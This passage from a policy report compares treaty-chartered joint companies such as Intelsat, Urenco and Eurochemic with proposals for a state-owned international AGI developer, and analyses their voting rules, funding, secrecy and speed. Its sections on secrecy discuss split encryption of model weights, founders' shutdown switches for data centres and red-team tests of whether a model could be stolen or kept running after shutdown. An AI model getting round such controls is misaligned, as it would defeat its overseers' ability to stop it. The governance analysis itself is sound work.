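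The product also affects speed. Eurodif, like Intelsat, had a dominant member and a proven technology, but it needed four new nuclear reactors to power its plant. Intelsat needed one small satellite and a rocket that the American government already had.

Comparisons with organizations outside the table are more useful. Inmarsat, the satellite organization for ships, copied much of Intelsat's structure but took much longer to begin service. Governments adopted its convention in September 1976, and the convention took effect 34 months later. Service began in February 1982, 65 months after adoption, compared with 10 months for Intelsat. Unlike Intelsat, Inmarsat had no majority member and no interim agreement to let it start early, and it was slower even though it leased existing satellites.

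CERN and Dragon, two European projects of the 1950s, can be compared with Eurochemic because their members were similar but their legal forms were different. Dragon was an experimental reactor in England, set up under the same European nuclear agency as Eurochemic. It had no shares or legal personality of its own, so the British atomic energy authority placed contracts on its behalf.

| Project | Form | Countries | Months from signature to start | Months from signature to first operation |
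|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurochemic | Company | 12 | 19 | 103 |
| CERN | Intergovernmental organization | 12 | 15 | 49 |
| Dragon | Joint project run through a national body | 12 | Under 1 | 65 |

CERN and Dragon, which were not companies, both reached operation much sooner than Eurochemic. This does not prove that the company form slowed Eurochemic down, because building a reprocessing plant is a different task from building an accelerator or a test reactor. CERN's planners had also been working under a provisional agreement since 1952, and Dragon could use an experienced organization from its first day. Intelsat had both advantages, through its interim agreement and COMSAT, but a project can have them without being a company owned by several states.

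### Research on mixed ownership and joint ventures

Economists have studied much larger samples of firms with mixed public and private owners. *Ownership and Performance in Competitive Environments* (Boardman and Vining, 1989) compared the 500 largest industrial firms outside the United States, using 1983 data. It used four measures of profitability and two of efficiency, and adjusted for differences such as industry and size. State-owned and mixed firms did substantially worse than private ones. Mixed firms were no more profitable than wholly state-owned ones and sometimes less so, perhaps because managers had to serve owners with different goals.

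This is a limited warning for treaty-chartered companies, because only about two dozen of the 500 firms were mixed, and governments may have bought into firms that were already in trouble. When Boardman and Vining repeated the comparison for large Canadian firms in 1992, mixed firms still trailed private ones but did better than wholly state-owned ones.

Gupta (2005), in *Partial Privatization and Firm Performance*, followed Indian state-owned firms as the government sold minority stakes on the stock market. Profitability, productivity and investment improved even though the government kept control. Gupta attributes this to the share price, which lets outsiders judge the managers. Most treaty-chartered companies lack this mechanism because their shares are not traded, although Scandinavian Airlines after 2001 is an exception.

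Research on joint ventures addresses the problem of several owners more directly. *Strategies for Joint Venture Success* (Killing, 1983) studied 37 ventures and found that those run by one dominant parent did better than those with shared management. *The Way to Win in Cross-Border Alliances* (Bleeke and Ernst, 1991) examined 49 alliances and seems to contradict this. It found that 60 per cent of those with evenly split ownership succeeded, compared with 31 per cent of those with a majority owner.

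Both results can be right, because Killing looked at who managed the venture, while Bleeke and Ernst looked at who owned it. A venture whose equal owners let a single management run the business would fit both results, and Urenco has had roughly this arrangement since 1993.

Having more partners also seems to make cooperation harder. *Do Multiple Parents Help or Hinder International Joint Venture Performance?* (Gong, Shenkar, Luo and colleagues, 2007) linked a larger number of partners in Chinese ventures to weaker cooperation, and weaker cooperation to worse results. *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* (Park and Russo, 1996) found that, among 204 electronics ventures, those between direct competitors were more likely to fail. Eurochemic fits that finding because its largest members were building their own plants.

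None of these studies timed decisions, and a firm may be profitable yet decide slowly, or decide quickly but badly. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt 1989) did measure time, but in only eight American computer firms. The fast management teams decided within about four months, while slow ones took more than six. The fast teams considered more alternatives. They looked for consensus, and if they could not reach it, the chief executive decided.

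Intelsat's 60-day rule and the ten-week limit on vetoing an Arianespace sale worked similarly. By contrast, the Joint Committee article in the Treaty of Almelo (UK government, *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, 1971) sets no deadline for the committee's unanimous decisions. An intergovernmental council could adopt deadlines and a fallback vote as easily as a company could.

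### What a fair test would compare

A fair test would pair companies with ordinary intergovernmental organizations that make similar products, have similar members and began at about the same time. For each decision, researchers would record when someone formally proposed it, when the managers sent it to the owners, when the owners agreed and when the first money was spent. These dates would show whether the managers or the governments caused any delay. The researchers would also have to check how the decisions turned out, to avoid counting hasty, bad decisions as successes.

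The sample would have to include failures. Every company in the first table reached first service, but many attempts did not. SIPRI describes a 1956 plan for a joint Western European enrichment plant, which lost momentum when the United States offered cheap uranium. France, West Germany and Italy agreed on another in 1957, but Charles de Gaulle rejected it after coming to power the following year. In 1975 Eurodif's members set up a second consortium, Coredif, to study another plant, as FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* records, but they never built it. Measured from 1956, joint European enrichment took about 17 years rather than three or four.

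The small number of cases is harder to overcome. The five companies took between 10 and 103 months to get from signature to first service. If ordinary organizations varied as much, a study would need about 26 of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that companies took half as long, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. To detect a saving of 30 per cent, it would need nearly 100 of each. Close matching could greatly reduce these numbers. If it halved the spread in times (measured on a logarithmic scale), about seven of each would be enough to detect that companies took half as long, though even seven good matches would be hard to find.

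Changes of legal form offer a more practical test. Intelsat, Inmarsat and Eutelsat became private companies between 1999 and 2001. Researchers could use board papers to compare how long each took to order a satellite before and after the change, with a satellite company that was private throughout as a control. This would measure the effect of leaving the treaty-based form, which is only part of the question. But the staff, customers and much of the technology would stay the same.

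### The case for each side

Defenders of the company form can argue that the delays came from governments, so giving more decisions to managers should save time. COMSAT kept ordering and running satellites while governments argued over Intelsat's permanent terms, and Eurochemic's managers found a design and a contractor much faster than its members approved more capital.

The weakness in this argument is that governments keep the hardest decisions for themselves. A change in voting power or a transfer of bomb-related technology would take longer to agree than a routine contract under any legal form, so part of the difference in speed comes from what is being decided. In the case of Urenco's Brazilian contract, the British energy minister, Tony Benn, told parliament in March 1978 that there was "no need for a veto" (Hansard, 1978), but the dispute with the Dutch was about nuclear weapons,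 and managers could not have settled it on commercial grounds.

The comparisons favour those who doubt that the company form made decisions faster. Inmarsat had nearly the same form as Intelsat but took more than six times as long to begin service, while CERN and Dragon had no shareholders and were faster than Eurochemic. Research on mixed ownership gives no reason to expect that adding shares to a government project will by itself make it efficient. However, there are only a handful of comparisons, and each has other explanations.

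Of the three kinds of speed, the evidence that the company form helped is strongest for operation. Starting early and avoiding ratification made founding faster, but projects that were not companies did both too. When the companies needed to change, their owners almost always referred the big questions back to their governments.

Urenco offers the best evidence on operation. Its managers can expand existing plants as customers sign long-term contracts, as World Nuclear News' *Urenco doubles expansion plans for uranium enrichment in the Netherlands* reports, without a new treaty each time. The IAEA group reported Urenco's estimate that a plant could start operating about two years after construction begins. Even here, some of the speed comes from the technology. Engineers can switch on centrifuges in groups as they arrive, so Urenco's managers can make a series of small decisions, whereas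 Eurodif's founders had to commit to one enormous plant at the outset.

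## Judging the proposals for an AI company owned by states

No group of states has founded a frontier AI company by treaty, but researchers have drawn up several plans for a joint developer, and seven European governments announced one in December 2026. The plans differ most over the United States. One would give it a majority of the shares, while the others are meant to free their members from depending on it.

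### Who proposes what

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) followed the 2025 report on Intelsat and offered a charter and a draft treaty in plain English. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.

The charter has nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the chip industry. Forethought leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to participate, although both could join later. The founders would buy shares, receive profits and hire an existing laboratory to develop the models.

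Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) mainly proposes giving other governments real influence over a few decisions and letting the United States run the rest. That should make the plan easier for Washington to accept and keep bureaucracy from slowing it down. Forethought describes the series as work in progress and doesn't plan to continue it. In a footnote, the charter's author reports becoming more hesitant about a joint project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to align AI with human intentions.

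*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford University's AI governance initiative, proposes a partnership without the United States or China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries that have AI researchers and computing capacity but are too small to keep up alone. They would pool their researchers, computing capacity and data in a few core facilities. Appointed leaders would have operational freedom under the members' oversight. The blueprint does not specify shares or votes, so the partnership could become a company or an organization like CERN.

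In early 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published *Building CERN for AI*. Despite the title, CFG prefers a joint undertaking to the legal form of CERN, the physics laboratory. The EU can create a joint undertaking for research under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, so national parliaments would not have to ratify a new treaty. (Euratom's joint undertakings, such as the Chooz power station, have a different legal basis.) Only representatives of the member countries would sit on the board, and companies would advise them. The body could license its models, rent out spare computing capacity and, if the board agreed, pay profits to its members.

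The newest project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, according to *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory will work on frontier models and should open in the second quarter of 2027.

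| Plan | Members | Form | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's charter | United States and eight allies, with others free to buy in | Intergovernmental organization with shares | Capital from founders and investors |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Countries other than the United States and China | Partnership, form left open | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure |
| CFG | EU countries and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada | EU joint undertaking | €30–35 billion over three years |
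| EFAI | Seven EU countries, with the European Commission | Public-private venture | More than €1 billion at first |

Of the four proposals, Forethought's charter is the closest to that of a treaty-chartered company, because it provides for shareholders, profits and a product to sell. It is also the only one detailed enough for its voting rules to be tested.

### Counting the votes in Forethought's charter

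| Owner | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Only if they are countries |

A country is in good standing if it has not attacked members or used more than 10^27 calculations to train a model without permission. The organization could change that limit. Countries in good standing would share the 10 per cent, half of it divided equally and half in proportion to population. If 195 countries qualified, Kenya would own about 0.06 per cent of the company, worth $600 million if the company were worth $1 trillion.

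Votes follow equity, and most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need more support. They include choosing the laboratory, deploying a model, releasing its weights, setting limits on the values it is trained to follow, judging who is in good standing and amending the treaty.

In Forethought's summary of the plan, a major decision requires two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. Neither the draft treaty nor the footnotes specify whether shares without votes count towards the total, and the result depends heavily on whether they do.

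Suppose companies buy the whole 23 per cent. If the total then includes only the other 77 points, the American share of the votes is 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5 per cent, just above two-thirds. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought those shares. The draft treaty also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members in good standing would have no votes. In that case only the founders' 67 points would count:

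| Shares in the total | American share of votes | Extra points needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| 77 points, without the 23% for sale | 67.5% | None |
| 67 points, founders only | 77.6% | None |

Other countries could bring the United States back below two-thirds by buying some of the 23 per cent themselves. They would need to buy just over 1 percentage point if countries in good standing had votes, but more than 11 if those countries did not.

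Keeping the non-voting shares in the total creates the opposite problem. If only the founders could vote, they would have 67 points together, barely enough for two-thirds of 100. With equal stakes among the eight smaller founders, the United States and seven of them would have 65.1 points, so any one of the eight, such as New Zealand, could block a major decision. The treaty does not say whether non-voting shares count toward the total, which determines whether the United States could make major decisions alone or would need the consent of every other founder.

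Requiring approval from two-thirds of the founders avoids both extremes, provided that the total includes only shares with votes. With nine founders, the United States would need the support of five others, and any four founders could block a major decision. Without this rule, the United States could rewrite the treaty alone if votes were recounted on a total of 77 points or fewer. The treaty itself should include the rule and a sentence on how to count votes.

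The smallest founders might also not get board seats. Forethought's proposal reserves these for countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. If the eight founders split their 15 per cent equally, each would have 1.9 per cent, but if they split it by the size of their economies in 2024, New Zealand would get about 0.2 per cent and the Netherlands about 0.9. Neither would then have a seat, even though the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-making machines.

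### Would the allies have any real power?

An obvious objection is that a company with an American majority would in practice be an American company. Forethought answers that, realistically, the United States would otherwise build AGI without the other founders, leaving them no formal say. It also suggests that these founders form a coalition before they approach Washington. Together they could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets to American AI or build a competitor. Forethought admits that such threats seem unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close.

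This is a reasonable answer about votes, but the United States would have other means of control. Half of the computing capacity would be on its territory, and the hired laboratory would probably be American. In June 2026 the American government made the AI company Anthropic cut off all foreign access to its two strongest models, less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended access to one of them to institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government later lifted the restriction (Winter-Levy 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). Four founders could block the release of a model, but they could not make the United States allow its export. The treaty would also need a promise from host countries not to use export controls against members.

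The timing of the permanent terms would also favour the United States. Forethought's proposal copies Intelsat's interim arrangement, with permanent terms due five years after AGI arrives or in 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States, which would hold most of the votes, might also have had AGI on its territory for years.

### Pace

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) reports that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The next table applies that rate to the time several joint bodies took to get started:

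| Body and period | Months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC, from proposal to operation | 10 | 7 times |
| Intelsat, from American law to first agreements | 24 | 100 times |
| Urenco, from commitment to treaty in force | About 31 | 390 times |
| Eurochemic, from commitment to treaty in force | 36 | 1,000 times |

These figures are only an illustration, because the trend could slow down or speed up. A hundredfold longer time horizon also would not make a model a hundred times more useful. Still, if founders took as long as Intelsat's did, the models available when they finished negotiating might be very different from those they had in mind at the start.

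The best answer to this objection is to do the drafting beforehand. Forethought wants detailed plans ready in case a sudden event changes political opinion, and it proposes having few founders. CFG would use existing EU law. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, is a joint undertaking set up under that law, and it was running ten months after it was proposed.

Although EuroHPC was founded quickly, it was slow to get going. European auditors found that by 2023 it had recruited only 21 additional staff, for a total of 36. EuroHPC blamed a lack of administrators and the difficulty of finding specialists. CFG adds that EuroHPC had chosen restrictive hiring conditions, including nationality requirements, that the law did not impose. An AI laboratory would have to avoid such conditions because it would be competing with private firms for researchers.

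The charter would also slow the company down after its founding, because deploying a model counts as a major decision. Suppose governments took ten weeks to approve each deployment, the maximum allowed for deciding on a disputed Arianespace sale. At METR's rate, a competitor's time horizon would grow by more than half in those ten weeks.

CFG has a useful idea for this problem. It proposes a governance plan in which members agree in advance on the capabilities that automatically trigger tighter oversight. The founders of an AI company could likewise approve safety tests in advance. Managers could then release any model that passed and consult the governments only about the others. This would save the most time with ordinary models but help less with the most capable ones, because nobody may know yet which tests to require for them.

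### Money and the lead of private firms

Fortune (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* that Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic has competitors of similar ambition.

Forethought's founders would invest in proportion to their equity, while countries in good standing would apparently get their 10 per cent free. The other owners would therefore have to cover that part too. A bill of $895 billion would divide as follows:

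| Owner | Equity | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $517 billion |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | $149 billion |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | None |
| Later buyers | 23% | $229 billion |

The eight smaller founders would pay an average of about $19 billion each. That is a very large sum for New Zealand but manageable for Germany or Japan over several years. The American payment would be harder to get through Congress, which could ask why taxpayers should fund what investors already pay for.

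A joint company would not have to raise the whole amount from governments. Anthropic's commitments run over many years, and much of the computing they pay for will serve customers, who brought the company $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But a new joint company would have no revenue from customers when it first ordered chips.

The European plans are far smaller. CFG's €35 billion is about one-twentieth of Anthropic's commitments, and EFAI's first billion is just over a thousandth. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because neither sum is meant to last as long as Anthropic's contracts. CFG warns that chips last about four years, so its initial funding could not sustain the project indefinitely.

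Abecassis and colleagues argue that bridge powers can afford to compete if they share the fixed cost of training, which doesn't depend on how many people use the model. They estimate that in 2028 the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion and the largest computing cluster $20.6 billion, but they warn that their method is unreliable. Extending their growth rate to 2030 gives about $38 billion for a training run, whereas Forethought expects $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Part of this gap may come from definitions, since Abecassis and colleagues count only the share of the hardware's cost that a run uses up. With estimates this far apart, founders could not set a sensible capital limit.

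The blueprint's timetable has already slipped. It relied on having five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. The EU did not open its call for seven gigafactories until the end of July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

Abecassis and colleagues respond to the private firms' lead by pointing out that DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France got fairly close to the leaders on much smaller budgets. They want the partnership to concentrate on new methods and on reliability, which hospitals and governments may value more than raw ability. They also report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who left for American firms long ago and may not want to return.

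Both replies support a more modest project than trying to build the best model. A partnership whose models stayed a few months behind the American ones could still protect its members if the United States cut off access again. Many of the members' firms would buy the better American model whenever they could, so the partnership would need the purchase commitments that Eurochemic lacked.

Governments can also help in ways private investors cannot. Forethought suggests they could promise years in advance to buy chips, commission power stations and waive planning rules for data centres. These measures would speed up construction whoever owned the developer, so they are a weak reason to create a joint company.

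### Secrecy

A thief could use stolen model weights far sooner than Khan could use centrifuge designs, and the owners would have no way to recall them.

A reader of Forethought's 2025 report commented that the spread of the technology could ruin the whole idea, because it would be hard or impossible to prevent in a project with many members. Forethought replied that the project could limit membership, require contractors and governments to meet strict security standards, and withhold some information from some members. It added that joining would give countries less reason to develop frontier AI themselves, and that some spread might be good because it would keep any one country from gaining too much power.

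The last point is correct but awkward for the charter, which relies on a monopoly to make AI development slower and safer. A leak to a friendly government might balance American power, unlike a leak to a criminal group.

CFG would also limit access, but by dividing members into two classes. Full members would have votes and could use the most sensitive models, while partial members would be restricted to less sensitive research and to models that run on remote computers. A member could lose its vote or its access for misconduct, and the others could expel it for serious breaches such as passing on technology. Expulsion would protect future models but not those that had already leaked.

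Besides setting rules, Forethought's charter would encrypt the model weights and divide them so that six of the nine founders had to agree before anyone could read them. One suitable method, Shamir's secret sharing, treats the key as a point on a curve and gives each founder a different point on it. Any six of the founders' points determine the curve and reveal the key, but five fit every possible key equally well, so five founders working together would learn nothing about it.

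The mathematics is reliable, but it protects only a stored model. Chips need the weights in a usable form to run the model, and training constantly produces new weights. A government that controlled the building could try to copy them from the machines. Some chips can keep data encrypted while they work on it, but the founders would need proof that this protection works against a powerful state with months of physical access.

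Forethought also wants switches that let the founders' leaders shut down the data centres, in case the United States tries to take over the project. It leaves open whether one leader could do this alone. If so, every founder would have a veto over the whole company, whatever the voting rules. If each of the nine founders had a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a shutdown through a mistake or a hack, the chance of at least one such shutdown would be almost 9 per cent a year. Requiring six founders to agree would nearly remove this risk, provided the same fault could not affect several of them, but would slow an emergency shutdown.

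Forethought concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept any foreign switches on its territory. A milder version would give each founder its own share of the chips, which it could destroy if others broke the agreement. But the American half of the chips would survive, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. The allies could therefore slow down work on the next model without stopping the United States from running the current one.

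An international company that depended on these devices should therefore test them before it trained any dangerous model. Independent teams could try to steal a harmless model from a guarded data centre, and to keep it running after the founders had used their switches. If the teams succeeded, the smaller founders would know that the devices did not protect them.

### Hiring an existing laboratory

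Forethought's charter answers several of these objections by contracting development to a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The project would start with experienced staff and working models, much as Intelsat started with a satellite that COMSAT had already ordered. The joint company would own the resulting models, and transferring the rights to them to a private firm would count as a major decision.

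The laboratory would need a good reason to agree. Forethought's main offer is money for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than it could otherwise afford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that this is enough, arguing in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that leading firms may find contract work less attractive than building AGI for themselves. Firms would have far less choice if the law stopped them from training frontier models on their own, but governments would then take away much of the value of their business and could expect lawsuits.

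If the project hired a laboratory, the laboratory would presumably also ask it to take over and pay for existing contracts for chips and data centres, which would be useless to the laboratory without permission to train AI models. Intelsat's founders, by contrast, had only one small satellite to take over from COMSAT.

COMSAT both managed Intelsat and represented its largest member, which caused resentment for years. An AI contract should therefore keep the laboratory out of its own government's delegation, end on a fixed date and allow the joint company to move the work elsewhere. Moving it would be difficult because the laboratory's staff would know how the models worked. The joint company would need some technical staff of its own from the start, or it would have to believe whatever the laboratory told it about safety.

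### The dangers of a monopoly

Forethought regards a monopoly as one of the main benefits of its plan. A developer without close competitors could pause for months during a dangerous period, refuse military uses and guard its weights more easily. The drawbacks Forethought lists are less innovation and a concentration of power that someone could abuse.

The founders' blocking vote is meant to prevent that abuse. For example, the founders could forbid the company to train a model loyal to one country or one person. This check would work only if the founders could inspect the models and the United States respected the result. A monopoly would also leave nobody outside to discover its mistakes, whereas competing laboratories now test and criticize each other's models.

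A narrower monopoly would reduce these dangers. Another note in Forethought's series proposes that an international project limit only the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to automate AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. The draft treaty partly follows this idea. Members could let other developers train very large models, with the organization's approval, if inspectors verified that those models could not do much AI research. Forethought is unsure whether this is technically possible. Writing software and doing AI research require many of the same skills, so a model good enough to sell to programmers might often fail the test.

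It is also doubtful that the company would have a monopoly. Bostrom points out that no legal form creates one, as the Soviet Union showed by setting up its own satellite organization despite Intelsat. China, which would not be a founder, had about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, according to Abecassis and colleagues. Forethought proposes shutting countries out of AI-related trade if they keep training large models without permission. China might accept the loss of trade, and the members would then have stopped competing with each other without ending the race with China.

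### Critics who prefer other arrangements

Bostrom proposes "open global investment" instead of a state-owned developer. Ordinary companies would develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. Shares could carry different numbers of votes, and a cap could stop any single country from owning more than, say, 20 per cent. The host government would promise not to nationalize the companies or impose special taxes on them. Bostrom presents this as an option to compare with others and says he is not strongly convinced of it.

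His argument about speed and money is strong. Such companies already exist, investors already fund them, and no parliament has to ratify anything. He also argues that American law protects shareholders better than it protects foreign governments. President Roosevelt had promised Britain in writing that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the Second World War, but Congress ended it in 1946. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a later law, but the American constitution requires the government to compensate owners, including foreign owners, when it takes private property.

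But one of Bostrom's own examples shows the limits of compensation. In the 1870s, the United States seized the Black Hills, which a treaty had guaranteed to the Sioux. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the Sioux were owed about $100 million, but they have refused the money because they want the land. Shareholders in an AI company would be in a similar position if Washington blocked exports of its models. In June 2026, foreign owners of Anthropic shares kept their shares but lost access to the model.

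Bostrom also concedes two advantages of the Intelsat model. An agreement between governments may seem more legitimate than a foreign corporation, and members might escape American tax on their share of the profits. He suggests that a project could combine the two approaches by starting as an ordinary company and adding a treaty once governments are ready to sign one. Urenco also combines companies with a treaty, but its treaty came first, and a successful AI company might see little reason to accept one later.

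Other critics doubt that joint development is the best use of smaller countries' money. Winter-Levy thinks the right strategy depends on how fast AI advances and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives. Controlling a part of the supply chain that the leaders need, as the Netherlands does with chip-making machines, would be valuable in almost every case. It would matter most if progress were fast and the gap large. Smaller countries would also most want a joint developer then, but catching up would be hardest.

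Some countries have no supply-chain leverage, though, and a threat to stop selling machines is costly to carry out. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more favourable to cooperation. It accepts that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but argues that together they can keep some real technological choice. They would not need a joint company to do so. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*, reports that a group that included the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager and the economist Philippe Aghion wants Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. This would be three times the EU's share in 2025, and national or private data centres could provide it.

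Many governments are asking for oversight instead of ownership. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). One proposal in Forethought's series would not create a company either. Once AI crossed a set threshold, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties on the use of AI. A month is very short by the standards of the bodies in the table above, so most of the drafting would have to happen before the pause.
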